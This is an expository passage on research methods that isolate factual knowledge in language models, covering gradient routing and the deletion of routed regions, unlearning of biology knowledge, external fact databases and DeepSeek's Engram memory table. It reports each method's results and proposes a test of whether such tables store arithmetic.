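Developers can also decide in advance where a model will store something, instead of searching for it afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) did this in *Gradient Routing* by blocking some weight updates during training. The whole model processes every text, but selected text updates only a chosen region, which the developers later delete.

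In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mentioned trees or forests. When they labelled only some of these stories, gradient routing removed more of the ability than retraining without the labelled stories did. The researchers attribute this to what they call absorption. Once the chosen region has learned to predict the labelled stories, it also helps predict similar unlabelled ones, so the rest of the model has less to learn from them. However, the model also became worse at predicting other stories, especially when the researchers routed more of the data.

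They also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the region was not selective at first, since it raised the model's loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on ordinary text and retrained it on two of the biology texts. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

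In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the technique and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. After they deleted these, the model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to regain its knowledge of biology, as many as a model trained without articles on biology and related subjects. A model treated with a standard unlearning method needed only 50. The technique also made the model learn other subjects about 5 to 6% less efficiently.

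Biology includes both facts and ways of reasoning, so this experiment separates one subject from others rather than separating facts from skills. Shilov and colleagues came closer to removing a skill when they deleted Spanish from a small bilingual model and kept English. Separating two parts of arithmetic might be harder. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that if a wanted ability and an unwanted one depend on the same computations, removing the unwanted one may necessarily harm the other.

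### Keeping facts in a database

Another approach stores facts outside the weights. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) used a language model to mark the facts in Wikipedia, then stored them in a database of 54.6 million entries. An entry might link Napoleon and "birth date" to 15 August 1769. During training, their model learned to request an entry whenever it needed one, but it was never trained to predict the value that came back. Training therefore did little to make it memorise Napoleon's birth date, though it could still learn that people have birth dates.

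The table shows results for a model with 382 million parameters. The first test measures how many claims in generated biographies are correct, and in the second, the model completes factual statements.

| Model | Biographies | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, same text | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Database on | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Database off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

Without its database, the model was hardly worse at biographies than the ordinary model, which knew few of these facts to begin with. The results on the statements are clearer evidence that ordinary training had put some facts into the weights. Even without its database, the model completed 38.5% of the statements, partly because some answers can be guessed from the wording. With its database on, the model did as well as the ordinary one on tests of language understanding, so moving facts out of the weights did not noticeably harm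 that ability.

Deleting a fact should then be as simple as deleting its entry. Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested this in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* by removing entries and asking the model for the deleted facts, with the database on and off. The model almost never gave the deleted answer when the database was off. With it on, the model still gave the answer in 0.7% to 13.6% of cases, depending on the version of the database, mostly because it retrieved a similar entry instead.

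Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, replaced the written request with a vector taken directly from the model, which lets the database hold facts that don't fit a fixed format. On a test of factual questions, their 360-million-parameter model did about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A very small model can thus answer many factual questions if it can look up the facts elsewhere.

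### Switching off a built-in memory

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, put the memory back inside the model but kept it separate from the other weights. Their design, DeepSeek's Engram, uses the last two or three tokens, such as the end of "Alexander the Great", to look up a stored vector in a large table. A gate then compares this vector with the residual stream and determines how much of the vector to add to the stream. The model has 26.7 billion parameters, including 5.7 billion in the table.

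The researchers compared the model that had the table with one of the same size that had extra MLP blocks instead. Both models trained on the same text and did the same amount of computation per token.

| Test | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| TriviaQA, facts | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| PopQA, facts about less famous subjects | 19.2% | 19.4% |
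| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| GSM8K, word problems | 58.4% | 60.6% |
| MATH, competition problems | 28.3% | 30.7% |

The table helped the model more on reasoning puzzles than on simple recall. Cheng and colleagues explain that an ordinary model uses several early layers to recognise a name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales". The table replaces some of this computation, which leaves later layers more capacity for other computation. In their measurements, the vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without a table.

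When the researchers switched the table off in the finished model, its scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their original level. It kept 29% of its original score on TriviaQA, answering about 15% of the questions correctly. On reading tests, where the answer is in the text, it kept 81% to 93%. This difference is partly due to the format of the tests. Random guessing would preserve about a third of the model's original score on the harder version of RACE, but almost none of it on TriviaQA.

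The effect on reasoning is less certain. Cheng and colleagues describe facts and reading as the two extremes, which implies that reasoning and mathematics fell in between. They focused on the extremes because the model had never trained without its table, so switching it off could disrupt complex tasks for reasons other than missing knowledge. Training with the table improved reasoning, but we can't tell from that how much reasoning depends on the table afterwards.

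### Do ordinary models contain the same split?

These designs show that a model can use language well while keeping many of its facts elsewhere, but not that ordinary training produces this separation. Zhao and colleagues had to stop their model from learning the marked facts, and Cloud and colleagues had to block updates to keep knowledge in its region. If ordinary models already stored facts separately, developers would have less need for such measures.

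The developers also decide what these designs separate. The database holds names, dates and places because the researchers marked those as facts. They could have marked the answer in "226 − 68 = 158" too, and the model would then have learned to look up such answers instead of calculating them. Engram separates by length, so any short sequence of tokens can have an entry in its table. Its gate responds to "By the way" as well as to names, and a three-token key is long enough for "7 × 8". The table could therefore contain parts of the model's arithmetic as well as facts.

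Researchers could test this directly with Engram. They could train such a model on text with some short sums left out, then switch off the table and compare the model's accuracy on sums it had seen and sums it had not. If the table stored sums one by one, the familiar sums should lose most of their advantage. If the model calculated them with its other weights, accuracy should fall about equally on both groups.
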